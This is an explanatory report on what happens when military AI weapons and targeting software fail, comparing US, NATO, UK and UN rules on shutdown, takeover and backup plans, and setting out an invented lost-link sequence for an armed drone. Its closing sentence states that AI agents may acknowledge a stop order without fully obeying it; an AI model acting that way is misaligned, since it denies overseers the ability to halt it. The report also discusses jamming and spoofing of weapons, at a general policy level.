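# When a military AI system fails: backup plans, human takeover and declining to deploy

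## What can go wrong with a military AI system, and what can people do about it?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) in weapons that can find and attack targets, and in software that recommends targets to the people who plan strikes. Both can fail, for example when a drone loses its radio link, an enemy feeds false position signals to a missile, or image-recognition software labels a tractor as a tank. What happens next depends on how engineers designed the system to behave after a fault. It also depends on whether someone decided beforehand not to use the system, whether anyone can still stop it, and whether the force has another way of doing the job.

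Much of the vocabulary comes from one US document, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which officials and lawyers usually cite as Directive 3000.09. (Since September 2025 the department has also used the name Department of War.) The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the department 90 days to issue an update. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026), written almost three weeks after that deadline, still relies on the 2023 text.

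### Three kinds of system

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Such weapons predate the current wave of AI. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it detects a target and then dives into it. Harpy homes in on radar emissions. The people who launch it choose the area but not the individual radar it attacks.

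Sources disagree about how far newer weapons have gone beyond this. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), Russia's V2U drone can reportedly use AI to perceive, select and attack targets with no operator involved. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses a stricter standard, under which a machine must be able to take a goal, plan its own route, navigate without GPS, identify the target and choose how to strike it. It ranks the V2U as the closest anyone has come, but holds that nobody has fielded a machine that meets this standard.

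An operator-supervised system is an autonomous weapon whose operator can intervene and stop an attack before unacceptable damage occurs. For example, the Phalanx gun on US warships tracks incoming missiles by radar. Once the crew has switched it to automatic, it fires without waiting for a command, because a missile that is seconds away leaves no time for a person to approve each shot. The crew can still order it to stop. ARI, a US advocacy group that wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal attacks, lists Phalanx with the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems among weapons that can, under defined conditions, attack without a person triggering each shot.

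A decision-support system recommends targets or actions to people and does not itself release weapons. The best-known US example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* lists computer-vision detections, target management and AI-enabled planning among its functions. Staff see the results on a digital map and decide what to do. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that the software was in every US combatant command, the headquarters that run operations in each region. In a memo of 9 March 2026, which DefenseScoop (2026) obtained, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made it a formal programme with stable funding.

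The same hardware can fall into different categories depending on how a force uses it. The US company Anduril markets its Altius drone as able to carry out a whole mission under an operator's supervision, but according to Just Security, its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each target. Used that way, the Altius is a semi-autonomous weapon, one that attacks only the individual targets or the specific group of targets that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that people are commonly said to be "in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" with supervised ones, and "out of the loop" when a weapon runs without supervision.

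Officials sometimes blur the difference between requiring human judgment and requiring a human in the loop. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a news report from June 2026, a Defense Department official said that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator has always been in the loop. The Congressional Research Service disagrees. It says that US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons and that the "human judgment" the directive requires need not mean manual control. The directive's text supports this reading, since it includes a procedure for approving weapons that select their own targets.

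### What counts as a failure

The directive defines failure broadly, to include any actual or perceived loss of intended function. Possible causes include human error, software faults, broken communications, jamming (drowning out a signal with noise), spoofing (imitating a signal so that a receiver accepts false data), decoys, and unforeseen battlefield situations. A missile that chases a decoy has failed even if every part worked as designed. Perceived failures matter too, because an operator who wrongly believes that a system is malfunctioning will stop relying on it, which also harms the mission.

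Directive 3000.09 is chiefly meant to prevent unintended engagements, meaning the use of force against people or objects that the commander or operator did not mean to attack. The term also covers collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the force's own orders and the commander's intent allow. If decision-support software marks a clinic as a barracks and a commander approves the strike, the definition, read literally, may not cover it, because the commander did mean to hit that building. Most people would still call the strike a failure. The directive applies only to weapon systems in any case, and CSIS argues that the update should extend it to the software that selects targets.

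Under the Department of Defense directive, "minimising" failure means reducing the probability and consequences of unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still achieving the aims of the mission. The department expressly ruled out meeting this standard by never firing, even though that would prevent a weapon from hitting the wrong person. The directive gives no figure for "acceptable".

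During a mission, the cause of a failure often matters less to the operator than how it looks. Some systems stop working. CSIS notes that most present-day drones fall out of the sky or drift off course when they lose the link to their operator. This ends the mission, but everyone knows it has ended. Other systems keep running but make visible errors, such as a munition turning away from its route or targeting software marking a lake as a tank column. Anyone watching can see the error and has a reason to step in.

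A system that is wrong while appearing to work is harder to deal with. ARI traces this problem to machine learning, in which software derives its rules from example data instead of following rules that engineers wrote. Such software does well on inputs that resemble the examples, but its accuracy can fall sharply and without warning on other inputs. In ARI's example, a model trained on overhead pictures of Houston would do poorly over Russia or Germany. It would still give confident answers, and operators might not spot the wrong ones in time. Updates bring a related risk. Wood and Hamilton point out that even small changes to a model's training data can shift its behaviour in ways that are hard to trace, so a new version may have a fault that the old one did not.

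### Who does what

The operator activates, watches or controls the system, and the commander orders or authorises its use and is accountable for it. Directive 3000.09 requires both to act with appropriate care and to follow the law of war, applicable treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. Rules of engagement are a military's own orders on when, where and how its members may use force. They can be stricter than the law of war, for example by requiring a senior officer's permission for any strike near a village.

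Developers make their most important choices long before a mission. They decide what the weapon does after a fault, what the operator sees on screen and whether the operator has a stop control.

Legal advisers are involved at two stages. Before a weapon enters service, US government lawyers review whether forces could use it lawfully. Wood and Hamilton distinguish this review from testing, which establishes what the weapon can do. During operations, a legal adviser advises the commander on particular attacks, but the commander decides.

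This division of labour does not settle who is to blame when something goes wrong. The official who spoke to NOTUS put the human operator first among those responsible for the lawful use of an AI tool. But the operator may have had no say in choosing the target, and almost certainly had none in choosing the training data.

### Where people can act

People can do something about a failure at three points. Before launch, they can decline to use the system. During the mission, they can stop it or take control of it. When the system is unavailable, they can turn to a backup plan, such as another weapon, an older method or an orderly end to the mission. An invented example shows how these options narrow.

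A reconnaissance drone spots six armoured vehicles on a forest road. A battalion commander wants to destroy them and has a loitering munition with a camera, a radio link and software that recognises vehicles. The munition needs twenty minutes to reach the road and cannot land after launch. It has two modes. In one, it proposes targets and attacks only those the operator approves. In the other, it selects vehicles by itself within an area the operator has drawn on a map.

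Before launch, all options are still open, and this is the best chance to guard against errors that will not show on a screen later. The commander can ask for a fresh look at the road, choose the mode that requires approval, shrink the search area, set a time limit or give the job to an artillery battery. The operator can object that snow has fallen and that testers tried the software only in summer, which would put the mission outside the approved conditions of use. The legal adviser can ask about farm traffic. Any of this might persuade the commander not to launch the munition. If the commander orders the launch anyway, an operator who refuses faces a separate legal question about disobeying orders.

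After launch, it is too late to decline to deploy the munition or to test its software in snow. While the radio link holds, the operator can still watch the picture, redirect the munition, reject a target it proposes or steer it into an empty field. The White House memorandum calls this ability to monitor and correct a system "controllability" and lists it among the qualities that national-security AI must have. In the self-selecting mode, the operator has just a veto, which helps only if the operator notices a mistake and reacts before the final dive. If the software labels a tractor as an armoured vehicle and the picture is grainy, the operator may not use the stop control even though it works.

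Suppose the column scatters into the trees. Just Security discusses a similar case, in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected twenty minutes earlier. People chose that formation as a target, but it is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to it, or whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible if the later attacks broke the law of war. Under the directive, a type of target, such as a particular model of tank, does not count as a specific group that an operator has selected. A munition that searches the forest for any tank is therefore operating as an autonomous weapon, whatever the commander intended at launch. If the link is working, an operator who is in doubt can call off the attack.

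If jamming cuts the link to a munition, the operator can no longer see it or stop it. Whether it abandons the attack or carries on then depends on what the developers built in and which mode the commander chose. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, a US loitering munition, could pursue a target that the operator had already selected even after losing the connection. ARI regards the loss of communications as the strongest military argument for autonomy, since a weapon that depends on a link is useless once the enemy cuts it. It also considers the risk of an unintended engagement highest in this situation, because no one can call the weapon back.

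The backup can still be used after the munition is launched, provided that someone prepared it. The artillery battery can fire if the commander kept it in range and its crew can aim without the munition's camera. Even then, the commander may not know whether the lost munition has crashed or is still circling, and will hesitate to send soldiers down the same road. If the munition has already hit the tractor, the artillery will not help.

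Decision-support software leaves people more room to correct errors. When it mislabels a building, no weapon has been launched yet, and staff can check the recommendation against other sources or go back to working by hand, though they may not do so under pressure. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) record the common objection that these systems worsen automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes. ARI, looking at the use of Maven in the 2026 war in Iran, considers it unclear whether human analysts can assess the software's recommendations and intervene as fast as it produces them.

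## What do existing rules require when a system fails?

Most existing rules on military AI failures concern weapons. The most detailed public text is the US directive of January 2023. A Senate committee, NATO, the British defence ministry and the members of a UN weapons convention have also drafted or adopted texts. Nearly all of these texts provide for some way to shut down a malfunctioning system, but they contain much less about who continues the mission afterwards, and with what.

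### When a weapon must stop or ask

The Department of Defense directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete an attack within a time, an area and other constraints that match the intentions of the commander and operator. Under the directive's central rule on failure, a weapon that cannot do this must end the attack or get further input from the operator before continuing.

Suppose the commander in the earlier example of the armoured column allows the munition to operate for thirty minutes in an area covering two kilometres of the forest road. The vehicles drive out of the northern end before the munition arrives. It is not allowed to follow them on its own. It can break off the attack, or send the operator a picture and wait for a new boundary. If jamming has cut the radio link, no answer can reach it, so it has to break off.

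The rule offers little protection against an error that stays inside the limits. If the software labels a tractor as an armoured vehicle, and the tractor is in the box at minute twenty-two, the munition can attack it within the time and area limits. Arguably, "armoured vehicles only" is among the constraints the commander intended, but software that has classified the tractor as armour will not detect that it is breaking that constraint.

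Loss of contact does not trigger the rule by itself. This rule allows a munition to continue if it can still reach its target within the time and area. The 2012 version of the directive had a separate clause on lost communications for some semi-autonomous weapons, which the department dropped in 2023. The rule covers only the end of the attack, so developers still have to decide whether a flying warhead then lands, crashes somewhere empty or destroys itself.

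The department requires testing, training and doctrine together to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will obey the rule. It sets no percentage for that confidence and does not promise that every weapon will obey every time. The amount of proof should rise with the possible harm. Before development starts, reviewers check that the test plans are adequate given the possible consequences of an unintended engagement or of outside interference with the system.

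### Screens, off switches and software fixes

The directive requires the operator's controls to be easy for trained operators to understand, for example through a display that shows which actions are the operator's and which are the system's. The display must also give transparent feedback on the system's status, and there must be clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions.

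The word "functions" leaves room for something between full operation and a complete shutdown. A designer could let the operator of the forest munition switch off target selection while the aircraft keeps flying and sending pictures. But the directive does not require such a degraded mode. It also sets no maximum time for a deactivation command to take effect, which matters when a munition is four seconds from impact. Status feedback is limited too, because a display can correctly report a healthy battery, a strong link and a working camera when the software has mistaken a tractor for a target.

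The directive also requires AI in weapons to follow the five ethical principles for AI that the department adopted in February 2020. One of these, "governable", requires that AI be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and that deployed systems can be disengaged or deactivated if they show unintended behaviour. The principle does not specify whether a person or the machine does the disengaging. In an operator-supervised system, it is fairly clearly the operator, but the directive does not require every autonomous weapon to be operator-supervised. For a weapon that flies out of radio range, the ability to disengage may consist only of a time limit and a geographic boundary.

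The directive is more specific about software fixes for faults that appear in use. Before a weapon that needs senior approval enters service, officials must verify that tests have shown its software can be reprogrammed fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Suppose a unit finds that a munition's software confuses tractors with armoured vehicles in snow. Engineers can retrain it on winter pictures and send out a new version. The update can't correct a munition already in the air, but it may prevent the same mistake later that week.

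Releasing a new version quickly is risky because it can bring new faults. The directive therefore requires tests after any change, to make sure that critical safety features still work. Changes to how a system moves between operating states, such as from searching to attacking, may require repeating the operational tests for the whole system. To save some of the time this takes, the department calls for automated testing, including simulation, wherever feasible. The services must also watch for changes in the operating environment that call for new tests, probably including the first snowfall of the year.

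### Who checks the weapon, and who can skip the check

Most new autonomous weapons have to pass a senior review before formal development and another before fielding. Three officials must approve each time. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second.

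In the first review, which covers design, the officials verify, among other things, that the weapon will stop or request human input when it cannot stay within its limits. In the second, they look for evidence that the controls work, that training is available and that engineers can correct the software quickly. There must also be ways to detect when changes in data, surroundings or use could cause failures. An approved weapon must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, targets or intended environment change substantially.

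Several kinds of weapon do not need this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to select their own targets;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks by missiles and other equipment;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed craft against equipment;
- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, to equipment.

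The Phalanx gun falls under the second exemption when it defends its own ship. The forest munition does not qualify for any exemption, because it has a mode in which it picks its own targets on the attack. An exemption removes only the senior review, so the rules on stopping, controls and testing still apply.

In cases of urgent military need, any of the four senior officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review requirements. The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts, but the waiver covers only the senior approvals and the review that leads to them. A weapon that enters service this way must still stop or seek operator input, and its operator must still have a clear procedure for switching it off. However, officials outside the programme would not have checked the weapon, so the unit using it would have to rely on the word of the service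 that built or bought it.

### What the directive leaves out

The directive excludes cyber tools, unarmed platforms, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, and autonomous systems that are not weapons, such as decision-support software. The requirements described above do not apply to these systems, but the law of war and other department rules still do.

Because of these exclusions, the directive covers only part of the forest mission. It applies to the munition, but not to the reconnaissance drone that found the vehicles, which is unarmed, or to the software that put six symbols on the battalion's map. If the drone's software made the first mistake and the operator chose a target from its picture, the munition could work perfectly and still destroy the wrong vehicle. CSIS's proposal to bring target-selection software under the directive would close part of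 this gap.

A larger omission is that the directive does not expressly require a backup plan for the mission. It comes closest when it requires "operational resilience" in the weapon's design and instructs combatant commanders to integrate these weapons into mission planning "as appropriate". A careful planner might take that as a reason to keep the artillery battery in range, but a plan without the battery would still comply.

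The directive requires the services to certify that operators understand what a system can do, and to review periodically whether operators and commanders also understand its limits, including under enemy action. It does not require operators to practise doing the job without the system. Deactivating a system is also different from takeover, in which a person resumes the task. An operator who shuts down a faulty munition has met the directive's standard, even if the six armoured vehicles it was meant to stop are still advancing.

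The directive limits commanders to uses that fit a weapon's testing and approval, but it gives operators no procedure for objecting to a deployment. It is binding inside the department, and people there can face consequences for ignoring it. But it is not an act of Congress, and the department can rewrite it at any time.

### The order to rewrite it

The presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, requires the directive to be updated by 3 September and reviewed every year after that. Its requirements for the content are vague. The update must ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command and be consistent with the rest of the memorandum, which calls for both faster adoption and assured control.

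The administration argues that delay also does harm. In the memorandum, the White House blames earlier administrations for bureaucracy that slowed the adoption of AI and kept advanced technology from the troops. It argues that competitors are already fielding autonomous systems with little regard for human oversight. It also expects well-chosen AI to protect US forces and to make operations precise enough to reduce harm to civilians. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that demand for AI within the national security agencies is growing rapidly. If these claims are right, a review that keeps a better weapon out of service for two years may lead to deaths that the weapon would have prevented.

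The memorandum does more than deregulate. It requires rigorous testing, and its definition of robustness goes further than the directive. The 2020 principles require the department to test and assure AI within its "explicit, well-defined uses". The memorandum requires "robust" systems, which it defines as those that keep up a level of performance under varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. A targeting model trained on summer images would have difficulty meeting that standard in winter. The White House also wants to stop vendors from disabling systems that US forces depend on, which is a different kind of failure from a software error.

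The memorandum defines "AI incident response" as preparing for, detecting, analysing, fixing and recovering from a loss of performance or data. Recovery is close to what a backup plan is for. But "AI incident response" appears only in the list of definitions, not in any of the memorandum's orders.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected within a week. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026), he warned that an update that weakened safeguards or disrupted reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He was particularly concerned about US forces stationed abroad, because an allied government might restrict American access to bases or airspace if an autonomous weapon killed civilians in its country. An enemy that understood this would have a reason to cause such an accident by manipulating a hastily fielded US system.

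Gallego put six questions to Hegseth and asked for answers by 26 June. Topics included protection against friendly fire, briefings for allies, and staff assigned to prevent civilian harm. One explicitly included targeting recommendations from decision-support systems, which the 2023 directive does not cover. None of the six was about what a unit should do when its AI stops working.

The letter came before any public draft, so Gallego was objecting to what an update might do. His point about manipulation is still serious, because the directive already counts jamming, spoofing and decoys as causes of failure, and the department learns whether they work by testing against a resourceful opponent. The timetable also gives him some support, since the memorandum's 120-day deadline for submitting standard methods for testing national-security AI fell on 3 October, a month after the new directive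 was due. The administration could reply that it had not proposed dropping any tests. The memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers" but does not identify any safeguard in the directive as one.

No updated directive appears to have been published by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. Wood and Hamilton were still relying on the 2023 text in late September. The rules could have changed without a public text, since the department could have issued internal guidance and the memorandum provides for its own classified annex. But any such changes can't be identified from public documents, so the 2023 requirements remain the ones to go by. Just Security has argued for updating the directive's definitions without overhauling them.

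The Pentagon has meanwhile continued to reorganise. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 2 December that the leaders of the Project Agincourt initiative had issued guidance for setting up the new command, which Hegseth had proposed only two months earlier.

### The Senate committee's version

Congress can impose requirements that the department cannot change on its own. It usually does so through the annual national defense authorization act, which sets much of US defence policy. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee included rules on autonomy in its text for the 2027 act, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported.

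Four provisions in the committee's text bear on failure. They call for human supervision, means for people to intervene in an attack or stop it, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and a repository of incidents.

The provisions on supervision and intervention would go beyond the 2023 directive, which permits autonomous weapons that no operator supervises, though how far beyond would depend on the details. A strict duty to keep every weapon under live supervision would be hard to reconcile with munitions designed to work through jamming, because the enemy could then disable them all by cutting their links.

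The phrase "fail-safe mechanisms for manual control" combines fail-safe behaviour and manual control, which engineers usually treat separately. Fail-safe behaviour is what a machine does by itself after a fault, and it has to work when no person is available. Manual control needs a person, a working link and enough time. A ship's gun can have both because its crew is nearby, but a munition that has lost its link fifty kilometres away can have only fail-safe behaviour. The phrase is still the closest any of the American texts comes to requiring human takeover rather than just an off switch.

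The repository could be the most useful of the four. The directive already provides for collecting data on systems after their initial operational tests, but it does not create a central record of incidents. With such a record, a brigade could learn that another unit's munitions had misread snow-covered vehicles the previous winter. Its value would depend on whether units reported near misses and whether the people who needed the reports could see them.

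The committee has approved these provisions, but they are not yet law. Each chamber of Congress passes its own bill, negotiators settle the differences, and the president signs the result. Provisions often change or get dropped during this process, so the committee's text shows only what one group of senators wanted in June. If the final act includes the provisions, they will be harder to get around than the directive, because the deputy secretary can waive the department's own review but could waive a statute only if Congress allowed it.

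### NATO, Britain and the voluntary declarations

NATO's 2021 principles of responsible use for AI include a governability principle that closely follows the American one. Under it, AI applications should allow for appropriate human-machine interaction, for detecting and avoiding unintended consequences, and for steps such as disengagement or deactivation when a system behaves in unintended ways. The principles cover military AI in general, so they apply to decision-support software as well as weapons. They are a political commitment among allies, and each country decides what a deactivation control looks like and how quickly it must work.

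Britain has gone further in turning principles into internal rules. Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, dates from November 2024 and puts the Ministry of Defence's five ethical principles for AI into practice. The principle on responsibility requires clearly defined means of human control throughout a system's life. Another requires AI-enabled systems to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. JSP 936 applies across defence, so a British staff officer using targeting software is subject to the same principles as the crew of an armed drone. The first part of a Joint Service Publication is mandatory for ministry staff. Like the American directive, JSP 936 binds the ministry that wrote it, and the ministry can change it.

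The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy began as a US initiative in 2023, and more than fifty states have endorsed it. It calls for safeguards against failure in military AI, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that behave in unintended ways, and for training so that the people who use or approve these systems understand their limits and are less prone to automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding. Its main value for a coalition is to give officers from different countries the same short list to start from when they compare procedures.

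The REAIM summits on responsible military AI have produced broader documents. The Blueprint for Action from the 2024 summit in Seoul calls for appropriate human involvement and for safeguards to reduce the risk of malfunctions and unintended consequences. It does not specify how to design a stop control or when a system should abandon its task. Support has also weakened. At the 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final document, and the United States and China did not sign.

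These texts reuse much of the same language. The 2023 directive, NATO's principles and the Political Declaration all repeat, almost unchanged, the Pentagon's 2020 wording on the ability to "disengage or deactivate" a system. Shared wording makes cooperation easier, but omissions in the original tend to recur in the later texts. The 2020 wording covers shutting a system down but does not mention carrying on without it.

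### The UN weapons convention

Of these processes, only the one under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons might lead to a treaty. The convention is a UN-backed agreement on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately, and 128 countries have ratified it. Its members gave a group of government experts from 2024 to 2026 to work out the elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The mandate left open whether that instrument would be binding.

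The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), one of the successive drafts the experts negotiated over, is dated 18 December 2025 and is more specific about failure than the NATO principles. Under this draft, states should ensure that people can deactivate these weapons in good time "and/or" that the weapons can destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. Because of the "and/or", a state could comply with a munition that no one can call back, provided that it blows itself up when its time runs out. That would stop the munition from circling for hours after a lost link, but it would not protect the tractor.

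Other measures in the draft would limit the effects of an error. Under the draft, states should restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a weapon can carry out by itself. A weapon should not be able to significantly change its own mission limits without human intervention, including by learning during use. The forest munition, for instance, could not redraw its box to follow the column. The American stop-or-ask rule has much the same effect, but it does not mention a cap on the number of attacks, and for a swarm of forty drones that cap could matter more than any boundary.

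The draft also calls for understandable controls, training in what the weapon can and cannot do, and measures to prevent and reduce automation bias as far as possible. Its wording on incidents is stronger, because states "must" have effective ways to investigate, report and act on those that may involve violations of the law of war. A crash in an empty field would probably not count, so this requirement covers less than a general repository of failures would. Like the American directive, the draft does not require a backup plan, and it does not cover decision-support software.

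The December draft was later revised. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a version from June 2026, a draft report from July and a revised draft dated 3 September. The group adopted its report by consensus the next day. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria's delegate complained of "important paragraphs deleted" and of fundamental changes that a few delegations had introduced at the last minute. The December draft therefore shows what the experts were discussing, but some of its provisions may have been changed or dropped.

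The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told the same meeting that the final text still included a requirement for control and human judgment, along with measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life. Governments disagree about what that requirement means. According to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye said for the record that the words create no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct human control. Russia accepted that human control is important but wanted each state to choose its form. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a legal analysis of the report, is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?", and these differences seem to justify the question.

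Human Rights Watch was more hopeful in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). It thought the report did not reflect all the progress the experts had made but gave states enough to begin negotiating a treaty. Their next chance to do so was the convention's review conference in Geneva in November.

Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiations on a rulebook but did not succeed. The conference agreed on 21 November to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted treaty negotiations to start by the end of 2026. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributed the outcome to opposition from the United States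 and Russia. The convention works by consensus, so one government can block a decision that most others support.

An accord in 2028 could still include rules on deactivation, but states would then have to ratify it and put it into practice. Until then, the existing law of war remains the binding international law on these weapons. It governs whom and what a force may attack and requires precautions to spare civilians, but it has no technical standard for what a munition does when it loses radio contact.

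### How the texts compare

The table separates fail-safe behaviour, which the machine performs on its own, from intervention by a person. "Shutdown only" means the text provides for stopping a system but not for a person resuming its task. The last column concerns only the text itself, since the law of war binds all of these states regardless.

| Text | Fail-safe behaviour | Takeover by a person | Backup plan for the mission | A way to decline | Binding? |
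|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Yes: end the attack or get operator input if the weapon cannot stay within its limits | Shutdown only | No express requirement | Limits on use, but no procedure for an operator's objection | Yes, inside the department; senior review can be waived |
| Senate committee text for the 2027 defence act (June 2026) | Yes, tied to manual control | Yes: intervention, termination and manual control | Not among the four provisions | Not among the four provisions | Only if enacted |
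| NATO principles (2021) | General: detect and avoid unintended consequences | Shutdown only | No | No | No |
| UK JSP 936 (2024), ethical principles | General: reliable, robust and secure | General: defined means of human control | Not in the principles | Not in the principles | Yes, inside the Ministry of Defence |
| Political Declaration (2023) | General: safeguards against failure | Shutdown only | No | No | No |
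| REAIM Blueprint for Action (2024) | General: safeguards against malfunction | General: appropriate human involvement | No | No | No |
| GGE on LAWS draft (December 2025) | Yes, but states may rely on timely deactivation instead | Shutdown only, and optional if the weapon can disable itself | No | Bans use if effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires; no procedure for an operator | No |

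## What should a weapon do by itself when it fails or loses contact?

A weapon that breaks off an attack under Directive 3000.09's stop-or-ask rule is still in the air, on the water or on the road, possibly with a live warhead. Engineers build in fail-safe behaviour that determines what it does next. The crew can often adjust the settings for a particular place and task, but only before the fault occurs.

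Fail-safe behaviour helps only with faults that the machine can detect. It can detect a lost link because expected messages stop arriving, and its sensors can measure a low battery or an overheating engine. If it mislabels a tractor as a target, it receives no such signal, so no fail-safe action starts.

### The options

Returning to base saves the machine, and it suits a reusable drone that has enough fuel and can still navigate. It works badly if the drone's unit has moved, friendly aircraft are using the same route, or the enemy can follow the drone home. A drone with faulty navigation may fly to the wrong place.

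Loitering, or circling a set point, gives the link time to recover. Many interruptions are short, for example when a hill blocks the signal. But loitering uses fuel and can keep the aircraft within range of air defences. An armed munition that circles for an hour with nobody watching it also endangers anyone who enters the area.

Landing ends the flight quickly, which is sensible over a friendly field but not over a motorway. Behind enemy lines, it gives the enemy an intact aircraft. Boats and ground vehicles can idle instead, meaning they stop moving but keep their computers and radios on. An idle vehicle is easy to restart, but an idle boat drifts and cannot avoid other vessels.

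Disarming makes the weapon unable to fire but leaves the rest of the machine running, so engineers can combine it with returning, loitering or landing. They have to decide whether the operator can reverse it. Reversible disarming lets the mission resume once the fault clears, while permanent disarming protects against a software error or an intruder rearming the weapon.

Self-destruction keeps the machine out of enemy hands and avoids leaving a live warhead in a field. However, the explosion has to happen somewhere harmless, and a machine that does not know its position cannot reliably find such a place.

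A weapon can also finish an attack that its operator has already authorised. Ukraine used drones with this ability in Operation Spiderweb, its June 2025 strike on airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, operators selected the final targets on their screens, but each drone could adjust its flight path after losing the radio signal and detonate on impact by itself. An enemy therefore can't save the target by jamming the link in the last few seconds. But once the link is lost, nobody can call off the attack if an ambulance pulls up beside the target.

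Searching for a new target after losing contact is a much bigger step than continuing toward one the operator has already selected, but an outside observer may not be able to tell which happened. A 2021 UN report described the use of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters, without a data connection between operator and munition. Some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous, but its manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator is meant to carry out the drone's precision strikes. Settling the question would take evidence of what the operator had selected before the link went down.

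Finally, a machine can continue in a degraded mode, with fewer functions or less autonomy. A drone that loses satellite navigation might steer by its camera and motion sensors and block any weapon that needs an exact position. This saves more of the mission than going home does, but it is harder to test. Six functions that can each work or fail give 64 combinations, and the Department of Defense requires additional testing for each new or revised operating state. Developers may reasonably support three or four degraded modes and end the mission in all other cases.

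### A lost-link sequence, step by step

A well-designed machine usually goes through several of these actions in order. The following example is invented, and a real crew would set the times and distances for each mission. An armed drone is watching a road 60 kilometres from its airfield. It flies at 2 kilometres a minute, carries two missiles and receives a short message from the ground station every second. Before take-off, the crew loaded a holding point, a route home and a list of empty areas where it could crash without hurting anyone.

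| Time since last message | Condition | What the drone does |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 seconds | One or two messages are missing | Continues its planned flight |
| 3 seconds | Three messages in a row are missing | Blocks new missile launches and tries a backup satellite link |
| 30 seconds | Neither link works | Disarms the missiles, climbs to improve reception and broadcasts a lost-link code to nearby aircraft |
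| 2 minutes | Still no link | Flies to the holding point, 10 kilometres closer to home |
| 7 minutes | It has reached the holding point | Circles for up to 10 minutes |
| 17 minutes, or sooner if only 40 minutes of fuel remain | Still no link | Flies home along the preset route |
| About 42 minutes | It has reached the airfield, and a short-range radio signal confirms that the runway is clear | Lands by itself |
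| Any time | It can't reach the airfield, or gets no confirmation while it still has fuel to divert | Crashes in the nearest empty area on its list |

The fuel condition overrides the timer because the flight home from the holding point takes 25 minutes and the drone needs some margin for landing. The sequence also needs a position check, since an enemy who jams the radio may also be sending false satellite signals. If the satellite position differs from the onboard motion sensors' estimate by more than, say, one kilometre, the drone should ignore the satellites. The motion sensors become less accurate over time, so after a long flight the drone may have to use the crash area.

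An attack already in progress needs its own rule. Suppose the operator launches a missile at a truck, the link fails four seconds later, and the missile needs the drone to keep a laser on the truck for another twenty seconds. The drone could finish the attack as long as its tracker has followed that truck without a break. If the tracker loses the truck, the drone should move the laser to empty ground that the crew picked before the launch, and it should not look for another truck.

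Setting the timers requires a compromise. A drone that leaves for home after thirty seconds without contact may abandon its mission whenever a hill along the road blocks the signal for that long, while one that waits ten minutes before doing anything could travel 20 kilometres unsupervised. One jammer can also cut the links of a whole group of drones at once and send them all to the same holding point, so each drone needs its own altitude.

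An enemy can also exploit this sequence by jamming both links for seventeen minutes, which sends the drone home. A commander who loses several missions this way will want drones that continue without contact, like Russia's V2U, which Just Security describes as able to operate where radio control is impossible.

If the link returns, the drone should report its position, its fuel and the measured state of its weapons, then wait for the operator to take control. The missiles should stay disarmed until the operator arms them again. An approval from fifteen minutes ago should not automatically take effect again, because a bus may have parked where the truck was. AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, may also acknowledge a stop order without fully obeying it.

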